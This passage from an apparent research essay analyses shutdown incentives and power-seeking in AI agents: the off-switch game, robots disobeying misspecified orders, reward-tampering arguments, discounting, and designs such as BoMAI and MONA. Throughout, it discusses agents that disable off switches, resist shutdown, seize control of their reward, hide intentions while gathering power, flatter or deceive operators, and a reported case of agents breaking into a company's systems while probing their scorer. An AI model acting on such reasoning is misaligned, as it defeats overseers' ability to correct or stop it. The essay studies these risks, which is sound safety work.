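A counterfactual learner is in much the same position, except that it is trying to learn what the user would have said under the safe policy. Pressing the user for an answer now may reveal little about that, so the learner has less reason to do it. It still has reason to investigate in other ways, and once it has finished learning, its reward function is as fixed as any other.

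### The off-switch game

In the cases so far, the world responded to the agent's actions in the same way whatever its reward was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe one where it doesn't. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a human. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan at once without giving her a say, for instance by disabling its off switch, which is worth U;
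- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell her the plan and wait, so that she can either let it proceed or switch it off.

The robot aims to maximise the human's utility. If she is rational, she lets it proceed when the action's utility to her, U, is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. The value of waiting is therefore the average of max(U, 0).

Suppose the robot thinks U is uniform between −1 and 1. Acting at once and switching off are both worth 0 on average. If the robot waits, the human lets it go ahead when U is positive, which happens half the time and yields 1/2 on average. Otherwise she presses the switch, which yields 0. Waiting is therefore worth 1/4 on average, so the robot leaves its off switch alone.

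Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

The power-seeking theorems don't apply to this game, because they assume that transitions stay fixed when rewards are swapped, and here what happens after the robot waits depends on the reward. Suppose the finished plan is worth 1 and being switched off is worth 0. Waiting leads to the finished plan. Now swap the two rewards. In an MDP, waiting would still lead to the finished plan, which is now worth 0. In the game, the human presses the switch instead, so waiting leads to being switched off, which is now worth 1.

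The robot's incentive to wait depends on the human's knowledge. If she pressed the switch at random, or lightning triggered it, waiting would give the robot U with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. On average, this is no better than the better of two other options, acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that treating the human as an ordinary part of the environment removes the incentive to wait, which is why they model her as a player.

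Options still matter in this game, however. Waiting keeps both outcomes open, which is valuable because somebody who knows U will choose between them. In a version with nine plans, the human chooses one of them or the switch. If the values of these ten options are independent draws from one continuous distribution, she picks the switch one time in ten. A fixed-reward agent in the switch example would choose off equally often, but here the human makes the decision.

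The robot also has no reason to prefer that the human make the choice, since it would get the same 1/4 by finding out U for itself and then choosing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this limitation in their conclusion. In their game, the human's choice is the only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

### What if the human makes mistakes?

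A robot has less reason to defer to a person who often makes mistakes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

How many mistakes a robot will tolerate depends on how unsure it is. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability, whatever is at stake:

| Robot's belief about U (uniform) | Best alternative to waiting | Waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which it won't wait |
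|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 10% |
| −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.8% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

In the last three rows, the robot's average estimate of its plan's value is the same. As its belief about that value narrows, it goes from deferring to a human who is wrong 10% of the time to bypassing one who is wrong 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which she errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

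σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is a human's decision to overrule what the robot would have done by itself. The robot has more reason to wait for her decision when it is uncertain about U, the plan's value to her, and when she is responsive, meaning that her chance of approving the plan rises quickly with U. A strong prior opinion about the plan gives the robot less reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the assumptions about beliefs and errors behind these results as typically unrealistic. It gives a solution for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, in which the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

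Designers could try to keep the robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. The power-seeking theorems also give the most reason to worry about agents with many options.

A rational human can also be wrong if the robot has seen something she hasn't. Suppose the robot's evidence puts U between −0.5 and 1.5, but hers suggests that the plan will do slightly more harm than good. She would press the switch, so waiting is worth 0, while acting is worth 0.5 in expectation, and the robot goes ahead without her. This can't happen in the original game, because she knows U exactly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyzes the version with partial information.

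### What if the robot's model is wrong?

The more damaging objection is that the robot may rule out the true value of U. In the last row of the table, the designers have let it consider only values from 0 to 1, which leaves out every possibility in which the plan does harm. If U is really −1 and the human reaches for the switch, the robot can't take this as evidence against the plan and can only conclude that she is making a mistake. Any doubt about her judgement is then enough to make it disable the switch.

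Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, examine this problem in a model where a human gives a robot a series of orders. The robot treats each order as evidence about what she values, then does what seems best for her. The robot with the best expected performance obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it sometimes disobeys, and does so more as it learns. In the long run it follows her orders only when they are optimal. An entry on the website Arbital calls the underlying difficulty the "problem of fully updated deference". A robot that defers because it is still learning what the human values will stop deferring once it has learned this, and from then on the fixed-reward results apply.

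That would be acceptable if what it had learned were right. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model lacks some of the features the human cares about is less obedient than it should be. In their example, three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. The robot assumes that the human's utility is a weighted sum of these features. No choice of weights makes the middle action strictly the best, so the robot never follows an order to take it. If the middle action were "stop", the human could repeat the order forever without effect. She might have a good reason to want the robot to stop, based on a third feature that the model doesn't contain.

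Everitt and colleagues warn that a misspecified direct learner may dismiss a genuine correction, citing Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.

These objections don't refute the off-switch theorem, which assumes a correct model, but they do show that the robot's good behaviour depends on its designers having specified that model correctly. Designers wanted an off switch in the first place because they might specify something wrongly. A fixed-reward agent resists correction if its reward function is wrong, and a learner resists it if its list of candidate reward functions is wrong or if it misunderstands how people's behaviour relates to their values. A list is easier to get right than a single function because it only has to include the true one, but even that is difficult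 for anything as complicated as human preferences.

Milli and colleagues suggest partial remedies. They recommend including too many features rather than too few, because irrelevant features make the robot more obedient and it still does better than a blindly obedient one. They also consider a robot that acts on the values that make the human's orders most likely. If its model is correct, this robot should nearly always obey the first order it receives. If it is about to disobey that order, it can take this as a sign that its model is missing something, and obey. Its behavior also stays the same if its designers misjudge how rational the human is, unlike that of the theoretically optimal robot.

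Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent ignores possible changes to its learning process. This does not rely on the agent to recognise its own errors, but it protects only against resistance to updates. If the user can now control the agent only by cutting the power, the agent will still account for the power cut as an event in the world when it plans, and a learner with the wrong candidate reward functions will avoid it for the same reason as the robot that took the detour.

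## How much power-seeking comes from the chance to tamper?

Agents that can't tamper with their reward may still avoid shutdown, but anti-tampering designs might remove a large part of their reason to seek power. To see how large, we need to compare these agents with one that can tamper. Several researchers have argued that an agent that can tamper would have an unusually strong reason to protect itself and control its surroundings.

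### Guarding an overwritten reward

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues compare the agent to a trained bear. As a cub, the bear does tricks because its trainer gives it fish. Once grown, it is strong enough to take the fish, so it no longer needs to do the tricks.

An AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory. Whenever the system did well in training, a program wrote a high number to that location. If the system understands this, it may realise it could write the number itself. It would then get the maximum reward at every step, even when it had no task to do. Bengio and colleagues conclude that if an agent maximises its total future reward and can overwrite the number, overwriting it is the best thing it can do.

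The agent must then stop its operators from restoring the number or switching the machine off, and it needs electricity and spare parts. Bengio and colleagues think these needs could lead it to take control of much of society and the economy.

The prospect of tampering can also affect what the agent does beforehand. If it is still too weak to stop its operators from interfering, it does better to hide its intentions and gather power first. It might therefore resist shutdown so that it can tamper later, even if it has never tampered before.

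A current-reward agent has no such plan to protect, because its present reward function gives no reward for a high number in memory. This design completely removes the bear's motive, but it leaves any reasons for seeking power that come from the task itself.

### How an agent might come to care about the signal

Bengio and colleagues build on a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, which explains why an advanced agent might pursue the reward signal rather than what the signal stands for. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with Hear This Idea.

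Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards could be explained by the number on the box or by the number the camera saw, since the two have always been the same. The agent can test these explanations by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then match the paper, which refutes the first explanation. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

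The argument rests on six assumptions about the agent and its situation:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when a test is worth doing.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. Testing the explanations costs it little.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
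6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to tamper, and the last two concern whether it could succeed. Cohen's examples of agents the argument doesn't cover all break one of the first four. A chess program probably breaks the third, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a computer on Earth. A very short-sighted agent breaks the fourth, because a test uses too much of the time it cares about. Cohen has also designed an agent that breaks the second. None of these changes makes the agent less able to take control if it has another reason to.

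Some researchers, including Alex Turner, have objected that reward selects which behaviour survives training and needn't become something the agent wants. One of the interviewers compares this to breeding from the best dog in each litter without the dogs learning of the competition. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to use some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it could tamper with that observation. This is a good reply for agents that have to work out their task as they go, but it is weaker for an agent trained on one narrow task. Cohen accepts that such an agent may simply pursue the task.

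### Would the agent turn passive?

One might expect an agent that already has the maximum reward to do nothing else, like the rats at their lever. An interviewer makes a similar argument to Cohen, saying that the agent should start by changing a line of its own code because that is surely easier than taking over the world.

Cohen answers that the agent can't just set its reward to the maximum and leave people in charge, because they may shut it down the next day. It gets the maximum reward in the long run only if it also stops them from undoing the change. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the same research, compares the agent to a heroin addict, except that the reward doesn't impair its thinking, so it can still plan to remove anyone who might interfere.

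Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), had already examined when a tampering agent would protect itself. They gave idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. A reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to set its reward permanently to 1, the maximum. The passive view is correct for this agent because nothing can damage it in this first version, so it has no reason to guard anything.

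Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's program. In the simplest case, the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. The original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step while its program is intact and 0 otherwise. An agent whose only goal is to preserve its program would get the same rewards, so the two agents have the same optimal behaviour. Ring and Orseau argue for this only in the special case but expect something similar under reasonable real-world conditions.

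Whether the agent is passive depends on whether anything threatens its reward. A machine that people can unplug faces such a threat. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent with a particular goal might first look for somewhere safe to use the delusion box. It could make itself safe by negotiating, eliminating threats or hiding, though hiding might look a lot like passivity.

Cohen and Hutter make a more drastic prediction in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They argue that the agent would compete with us for all the energy there is, because more energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people will damage the camera. In the interview, Cohen says the agent would act to cut its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

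Such a small gain could justify a huge effort because the agent has no better use for the energy. An agent that wants to build bridges has to divide its steel between bridges and defences, but one whose reward is already at the maximum can use all its resources for defence. Subtracting a penalty for energy use from the reward would not prevent this, because an agent that has overwritten its reward has overwritten the penalty too. The argument holds only if the agent pursues every possible improvement. One that stopped at a 99% chance of keeping its reward might build modest defences and not interfere with anyone.

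### Reasons that don't depend on tampering

Ring and Orseau also describe an agent whose goal is to learn as much as possible about its environment. It avoids the delusion box, because a box that shows the agent only what it has programmed teaches it nothing. But it still tries to survive once the environment can alter its program, because it can't keep learning if something replaces it. Survival alone isn't enough, since the agent must also explore to find things it doesn't know.

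Bengio and colleagues likewise argue that self-preservation and power-seeking would help with almost any goal. They treat tampering as an additional reason to seek power, so removing it would leave the general problem in place. Cohen agrees that an agent that cared only about the true number on the magic box might seek power to make sure the world went well. He adds that the agent needn't seek power if the reward reported one person's satisfaction, because that person might not be satisfied if the agent took over.

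Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a more general argument about agents that regard their goal as settled and see no benefit in being corrected. People's ability to stop such an agent before it finishes lowers its expected success. This can be true even when its goal is human welfare. An agent with that goal might persuade the people it was meant to help never to use the off switch, though it wouldn't kill them. Clark's argument involves no tampering, but it covers only goals that require the agent to keep running.

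### The switch example with a tampering option

The switch example allows a direct comparison. The figures in the rest of this section are calculated from the definitions and do not appear in any paper.

As before, the agent can enter the off state or go to a hub that leads to k end states. Each state has a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. This version adds one more end state, which the agent can reach only from the hub. In that state, the agent has overwritten its reward signal, so it observes a reward of 1 forever, whatever its reward function. The agent maximises its average observed reward.

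The off state can't be worth more than 1, so switching off isn't strictly optimal under any reward function. It could tie if the off state were worth exactly 1, but this has probability zero. If the agent has a fixed reward and can't tamper, switching off is optimal for 1/(k + 1) of reward functions, as calculated earlier.

| Ordinary end states (k) | Share avoiding shutdown if the agent can tamper | Share avoiding shutdown with a fixed reward |
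|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 9 | 100% | 90% |
| 99 | 100% | 99% |

With nine ordinary end states, preventing tampering lowers the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from 100% to 90%. The reduction is smaller when the agent has more ordinary end states available.

The baseline is open to dispute, however. Clark reports that the philosopher Gallow would give an agent with randomly selected desires no better than even odds of making choices that promote its survival. If Gallow is right, the first row is closer to the truth, and preventing tampering could remove half of the tendency.

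The 100% figure doesn't come from the power-seeking theorems. Under the theorems, the extra state would be like any other, with a reward that could be high or low, so the off state would be optimal for 1/(k + 2) of reward functions. With nine ordinary end states (k = 9), blocking the extra state would raise this share only from 1/11 to 1/10. Tampering has a larger effect because the observed reward in the extra state is always the maximum, however the other rewards are rearranged.

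### How often and how strongly

The percentages show how many reward functions favour staying on, but not how much the agent loses if it is switched off. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, there are nine ordinary end states, and operators switch the agent off at the hub. Averaged over reward functions, an agent that could have tampered loses 0.5 per step, because it gets 0.5 when off instead of 1. An agent with a fixed reward loses 0.4, because its best end state would have given it 0.9. By this measure too, preventing tampering removes only a fifth of the incentive.

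The result is very different if honest work earns much less than the highest number the agent can write. If ordinary rewards run only from 0 to 0.1 while tampering still gives 1, the average loss is 0.95 with tampering and 0.04 without it, a ratio of about 24. The shares in the table stay the same, because they depend only on which option is best. An anti-tampering design could therefore leave the agent preferring to stay on under 90% of reward functions while greatly reducing how much it would give up to stay on. This partly supports the intuition that tampering is what makes control so attractive.

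### Limits of the comparison

In the example, tampering always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, and that a failed attempt leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever. If ordinary rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions for which off is optimal becomes

(1 − qᵏ⁺¹)/(k + 1)

With nine ordinary end states, the agent prefers to shut down about 1% of the time when q, the chance that tampering succeeds, is 0.99. This rises to 6.5% when q is 0.9 and almost exactly 10% when q is 0.5. An even chance of tampering successfully therefore hardly changes how often the agent prefers to shut down.

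But the penalty for failure matters a lot. If operators respond to a failed attempt only by switching the agent off, an agent that would otherwise have chosen to shut down loses nothing in the long run by trying to tamper first. Even a one-in-a-million chance of success then makes trying strictly better than shutting down at once, unless being off already gives the maximum reward.

The agent also maximises its long-run average reward, so the extra step it takes to reach the tampering state does not lower that average. If it discounts later rewards, the off state can be strictly optimal. With uniformly distributed rewards, this happens for 0.5% of reward functions at γ = 0.99. Like the theorems, the calculation does not account for designers' efforts to write a good reward function.

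No experiment has produced realistic versions of these percentages. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of their research into exploiting the scoring system. The finding suggests that interest in a scorer can lead agents to break into other people's computers, but it doesn't test the theorems, which compare optimal choices across many reward functions in a known environment. It also can't show how much of the behaviour came from the chance to tamper. To measure that, researchers would have to see whether similar agents still broke in when they had no way to influence their scores.

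## How much depends on a long horizon?

Most of the shutdown figures so far describe an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent will pass through any number of worthless states to reach a slightly better final outcome. Many real agents discount later rewards, and some designers shorten an agent's horizon on purpose, so it matters how fast the tendency to avoid shutdown weakens as the discount factor γ falls.

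The theorems don't settle how much depends on a long horizon. Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate but rarely covers shutdown. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 cover shutdown, but only for average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1.

### Just below γ = 1

For any single reward function, the optimal policy may change as γ rises, as the vacuum cleaner's did at 0.4, but only a finite number of times. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an early version of the paper that contains the theorems, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) showed that in an environment with N states and no randomness, the ranking of two plans can reverse at most 2N − 2 times. After the last change in the optimal policy, making the agent more farsighted makes no difference. A policy that stays optimal from that point on is called Blackwell optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell.

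In the later version, Turner and colleagues prove that POWER and the probability that an action is optimal both approach a limit as γ approaches 1, but they leave open how the limiting probability relates to average reward.

The early version answers that question in a special case. If nothing is random, rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and every future worth considering ends in a 1-cycle, then a Blackwell optimal policy is equally likely to lead to each 1-cycle. Turner and colleagues apply this to a small grid from a standard AI textbook, treating one cell as shutdown, and find that 10/11 of reward functions have Blackwell optimal policies that avoid it. If the agent would end up there without preventive action, the optimal policies for the same 10/11 take that action, however complex it is.

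The phrase "however complex" depends on Blackwell optimality, which in effect lets γ be as high as necessary for each reward function. An agent with one fixed γ may discount later rewards too heavily for a long preventive plan to be worthwhile.

### The switch example with discounting

The switch example shows what happens at a fixed γ. As before, the figures are calculations from the definitions and not published results.

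An agent that goes to the hub collects the hub's reward for one step and the best end state's reward from then on. Averaged over its discounted time, this is worth

(1 − γ) × R(hub) + γ × R(best end state)

and shutting down is worth R(off). The discount rate therefore only determines how much the hub counts compared with what lies beyond it.

With nine end states, the agent's choice depends on where off ranks. The shares below hold for independent draws from any continuous distribution, and within any orbit whose rewards are all different:

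| Rewards | Share | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Off beats the hub and every end state | 9.1% | Shuts down at any γ |
| The hub and the best end state both beat off | 49.1% | Stays on at any γ |
| Off beats the hub, but the best end state beats off | 40.9% | Shuts down if γ is low, stays on if it is high |
| Off beats every end state, but the hub beats off | 0.9% | Stays on if γ is low, shuts down if it is high |

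The horizon makes a difference for about 42% of reward functions. Shutdown is optimal for half of all reward functions when γ is close to 0, and for one tenth when γ is close to 1.

What happens in between depends on the sizes of the rewards. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that off has a lower reward than some number in that range is the number itself. The chance that the agent stays on is therefore the average value of going to the hub, which with k end states is (1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1). This gives

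P(off is optimal) = 1/2 − γ(k − 1)/(2(k + 1))

For nine end states, this is 0.5 at γ = 0, 0.3 at γ = 0.5 and 0.14 at γ = 0.9, which is already close to the long-run figure of 0.1.

The result can be very different with other rewards. Suppose the rewards of the twelve states are 0, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, each ten times closer to 1 than the last. At γ = 0.9, off is strictly best for 50.9% of the orbit. For example, if off is worth 0.99, the hub 0.9 and the best end state 0.999, going to the hub is worth 0.9891, which is less than 0.99. The agent loses more from one step at the hub than it gains from reaching an end state that is barely better than off.

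Most reward functions in this orbit favour shutdown, so the claim that most favour staying on is false there. A higher γ doesn't rule out such cases. At γ = 0.99, the same 50.9% favour shutdown if each successive reward is a hundred times closer to 1, and a similar orbit exists for any γ below 1. Corollary 6.14 therefore has no version that holds for every orbit at a fixed discount rate. This fits a remark in the early version of the paper that in some environments there is no γ beyond which the optimal policies stop changing for every reward function, although they stop changing for most once γ is close enough to 1.

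Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover the switch example, so none of this contradicts it. The proposition would cover the example if shutting down took two steps, as reaching an end state does, with the agent first entering a "closing down" state that leads only to off. Most reward functions, in the theorems' sense of "most", would then favour staying on at any γ.

### When the better states are far away

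Staying on may pay off only after a long time. Suppose the agent has to pass through n states, each with its own uniform reward, before it reaches the nine end states. The weight on the end states falls from γ to γⁿ, and the share of reward functions for which off is optimal becomes 0.5 − 0.4γⁿ:

| γ | 1 step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 45% | 50% |
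| 0.99 | 10% | 17% | 35% |
| 0.999 | 10% | 11% | 14% |

Turner and colleagues prove a matching result for POWER in the early version. If only one path of n steps leads onward from a state, that state's POWER is (1 − γⁿ) times the mean reward plus γⁿ times the POWER at the end of the path. The longer the path, the closer the state's POWER is to that of a state with no options.

A discount rate applies per step, and a step can be any length of time. At γ = 0.99, the weight on later rewards halves every 69 steps. That is about seven seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second, and about ten weeks for a program that acts once a day. A plan to disable its off switch by next month would hardly matter to the robot but might matter to the program.

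The 50% figure for a very short-sighted agent comes from the agent having only two moves to choose from. If it had ten, and one of them led to off, an agent with γ close to 0 would choose off for one reward function in ten. The early version shows that when the rewards of states are drawn independently from one distribution, each next state is equally likely to be the best for such an agent. A short-sighted agent doesn't avoid shutdown for the sake of later options, but that doesn't make it likely to shut down.

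### How much an agent would give up to stay on

The shares also don't measure how strongly an agent prefers to stay on. In Saklakov's model, where the agent gets a reward of 1 per step only while it runs, the strength of that preference depends on γ.

If people shut the agent down with probability p at each step, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Escaping their control is worth γ/(1 − γ) before any cost, because the agent earns nothing in the step in which it escapes. Setting these equal gives a threshold that depends only on p:

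γ = 1/(1 + √p)

With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, an agent that loses only one step's reward by escaping will do so only if its discount factor γ is above about 0.909. At γ = 0.9 it stays, because the lost reward outweighs the later safety. At 0.95, it would give up a further 2.2 steps' worth of reward to escape, compared with 48.75 at 0.99 and about 908 at 0.999.

The threshold depends on the risk of shutdown. If the chance of shutdown is one in ten thousand per step, escape becomes worthwhile only above γ = 0.99. This suggests that a moderately short horizon could protect operators who rarely use the switch, but only if the agent's chance of being shut down is that low and resisting means giving up some reward.

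### Where POWER lies in a grid

The horizon also affects which states give an agent the most POWER. In an example from the early version, one state leads straight to two terminal states, and another leads to three terminal states after one extra step. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the state with three options has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

Numerical experiments on grid worlds show the same effect on a larger scale. They estimate POWER from many random draws of rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. In a maze, when γ = 0.01, all the junctions have about the same POWER, corridors have less and dead ends have least. When γ = 0.99, POWER is highest at a few junctions near the middle of the maze, which are within seven steps of every cell. A junction near the edge has as many immediate exits but less POWER than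 these, because the far corner is at least ten steps away. An irregular grid of 220 cells gives a similar pattern.

These peaks can look more important than they are because each map's colours run from its own lowest POWER to its highest. The colours show which cells have more POWER, but not how much more. At γ = 0.99, the bound on reversible moves limits the difference in POWER between neighbouring cells to 0.01. The farsighted agent has more POWER everywhere than a shortsighted one, and its exact position makes little difference.

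Shutdown differs because the agent can't undo it. By direct calculation, an agent in a corridor of the 220-cell grid has POWER 3/4 when γ is close to 0, because it can choose the best of three cells. Its POWER rises to about 0.995 as γ approaches 1. The off state has POWER 1/2 at every γ. Lengthening the horizon therefore roughly doubles the POWER the agent would lose by shutting down, from 0.25 to 0.495.

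### Foresight hidden in the reward

All these comparisons change γ and keep the reward functions the same. But a designer chooses both, and a suitable reward can make a short-sighted agent act like a farsighted one. Turner and colleagues prove that any set of optimal policies at one discount rate between 0 and 1 is also optimal at any other, under a different reward function. If the original rate is γ and the new one is γ′, the new reward for a state is its optimal value at γ, minus γ′ times the highest expected optimal value of the next state, also at γ, that any action can give.

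Take the switch example with two end states, A and B, and let the first column of numbers be the original rewards:

| State | Original reward | Value at γ = 0.9 | New reward for γ′ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.6 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Hub | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| A | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original rewards, an agent with γ = 0.9 goes to the hub on its way to A. An agent with γ = 0.1 shuts down, because it gives little weight to rewards beyond its next step and the hub itself is worth nothing. Under the new rewards, the agent with γ = 0.1 also goes to the hub, because the hub is now worth 8 without counting the rewards that come after it.

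A low discount rate therefore guarantees nothing about an agent whose reward already accounts for the future. Hudson's corrigibility transformation relies on this, pairing a discount rate of 0 with scores based on a long-term goal. Designers do something similar whenever they give an agent extra reward for making progress, and they may unintentionally reward it for keeping its options open.

### An agent in a closed room

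Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent, BoMAI, that combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It maximizes only the reward in its current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent's output can affect the outside world only after it can gain no more reward from that episode.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) contrasts this with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. AIXI would eventually seek unlimited power to control its own reward. BoMAI may also know enough to make dangerous plans for the outside world, but if it believes its reward stops when the door opens, it would gain nothing by carrying them out.

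The agent has to learn that events outside the room don't affect its reward. This is difficult because a hypothesis that ties its reward to those events might fit its experience equally well. BoMAI therefore starts with a bias towards hypotheses that need little memory, since modelling the outside world takes much more. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent becomes human-level intelligent and unambitious in the limit.

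The room and the short horizon are both needed to remove the agent's incentive to seek power outside the room. If the agent cared about later episodes, it would have a reason to influence what the operator does after leaving, for example so that she returns with easier tasks. If it worked in short episodes but had an internet connection, it could gain a lot of power within one episode and might use it to take control of its reward.

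A discounting agent always gives distant states some weight, so a large enough reward could still attract it, but rewards beyond a hard cut-off have no effect. Suppose an agent in the switch example counts the next T steps equally and ignores everything after them. If the nine end states are n steps away, and n is no larger than T, off is optimal with probability 0.5 − 0.4(1 − n/T). For an episode of ten steps, this is 14% if the end states are one step away, 30% if they are five away and exactly 50% if they are ten or more away. The room is meant to put everything outside it beyond the cut-off.

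The design doesn't prevent tampering inside the room. The agent could still flatter or deceive the operator into giving it a high reward. It may also prefer her to stay until the episode is due to end, since opening the door early would reduce its reward. This is an inference from the design, but it means a small version of the shutdown problem remains. The agent may have some reason to seek power over the operator during the episode, though it has none to seek power over the outside world.

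The guarantee also covers only what happens eventually. The paper offers only informal arguments about the period before the agent is almost certainly unambitious. One is that an agent is unlikely to end up unambitious by accident, so its design was probably pushing it in that direction from the start. That is reasonable, but a single dangerous act during that period could be enough to cause harm. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) repeats the claim that no other single algorithm has such a proof. It also compares BoMAI to minimax, which solves a game by considering every line of play. Both are impractical as they stand and useful mainly as something to approximate.

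Even a practical version would be very limited, because each task would have to fit into one episode. The agent couldn't run a laboratory or manage a project that lasts for months. It could only give advice, which the operator would have to take out of the room and use without the agent's help.

### Leaving foresight to an overseer

MONA is meant to recover some of the lost ability. The agent looks only one step ahead, but Farquhar and colleagues define the overseer's approval as an estimate of how much an action has improved the agent's future prospects. The agent can therefore take the first step of a long plan if the overseer recognizes that step's value.

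The agent still acts with foresight, but more of it comes from a person and less from the agent's own optimisation. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this removes the agent's reason to learn strategies that the overseer can't follow. Such a strategy earns no extra approval, and carrying it out probably has some downside. They expect this to turn multi-step reward hacking into single-step hacking, which they consider easier to deal with.

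This design puts no barrier around the reward, so the agent in the test with the boxes could still have blocked the camera. It didn't because the benefit would have come later, after a step that earned no reward, and MONA doesn't count later rewards towards earlier actions. The short horizon therefore prevented the tampering, but it wouldn't prevent tampering that is rewarded immediately.

Whether a MONA agent avoids shutdown depends largely on the overseer. Suppose she gives each action in the switch example approval equal to the discounted value of everything that could follow it. The agent then makes the same choices as a farsighted agent. With nine end states and a discount rate close to 1 in her estimates, it shuts down for only about one reward function in ten. This is the same effect as in the table with A and B, except that a person now supplies the numbers. If she instead strongly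 approves of shutting down on request, the agent shuts down when asked, even if an end state would have given it a higher reward forever.

This limits the agent to actions the overseer can recognise as good. A chess player trained this way would learn to sacrifice a piece only if the overseer could see that the sacrifice was good. Basing approval on how actions turn out would remove that limit, but it risks the multi-step hacking that returned in the loan test.

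## Which features of the environment carry the conclusion?

For most reward functions to favour staying on, the environment needs the right structure as well as a long horizon. Turner and colleagues' proofs require one set of futures to contain an exact copy of another, and the options to lie on separate branches. Their conclusion about shutdown also depends on treating "off" as a single state. The numbers for the small examples below are calculated from the definitions unless a source is named.

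### What counts as a copy

The theorems compare whole futures, so having more options isn't the same as being able to reach more states. Turner and colleagues contrast POWER with an older measure called empowerment, which in a world without randomness depends only on how many states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. In an example similar to one they give, a robot chooses between a red corridor, which leads only to the kitchen, and a blue corridor, which leads only to the study. A second robot has the same choice, but each corridor leads to both rooms.

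Each robot has two possible locations after one step and two after two steps, so they have the same empowerment. But the second robot can choose its corridor and room independently, which gives it four possible futures. These include a copy of the first robot's two, so by Proposition 6.6 the second robot has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions.

The copy must also match the original's probabilities exactly. Suppose a left door leads to two permanent parking spots and a right door leads to three. The robot has a loose wheel, and when it aims for either spot on the left, it ends up in the other 10% of the time. Two of the spots on the right behave the same way, and the robot can reach the third reliably. Swapping each left spot with its counterpart on the right turns each 90–10 split on the left into one on the right, so the right contains a copy of the left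 and Theorem 6.13 applies.

Suppose the floor on the right is slightly more slippery, so the split there is 89–11. No relabelling of the states can turn 90–10 into 89–11, so the theorem no longer applies to the choice, even though the right side still has its extra parking spot. Turner and colleagues warn of this kind of problem when they say that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet.

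Any state where the agent can stay forever is a copy of the off state, but the agent must be able to end up there with certainty, because shutting down is certain to turn it off. Many of the agent's other plans could go wrong, so shutdown is a harder case than it may seem.

Take the switch example with two end states, A and B, and suppose the agent lands in the wrong one 10% of the time. It maximises average reward, and the three permanent states are worth 0, 9.5 and 10 in some order:

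| Off | A and B | Best expected reward from the hub | Better choice |
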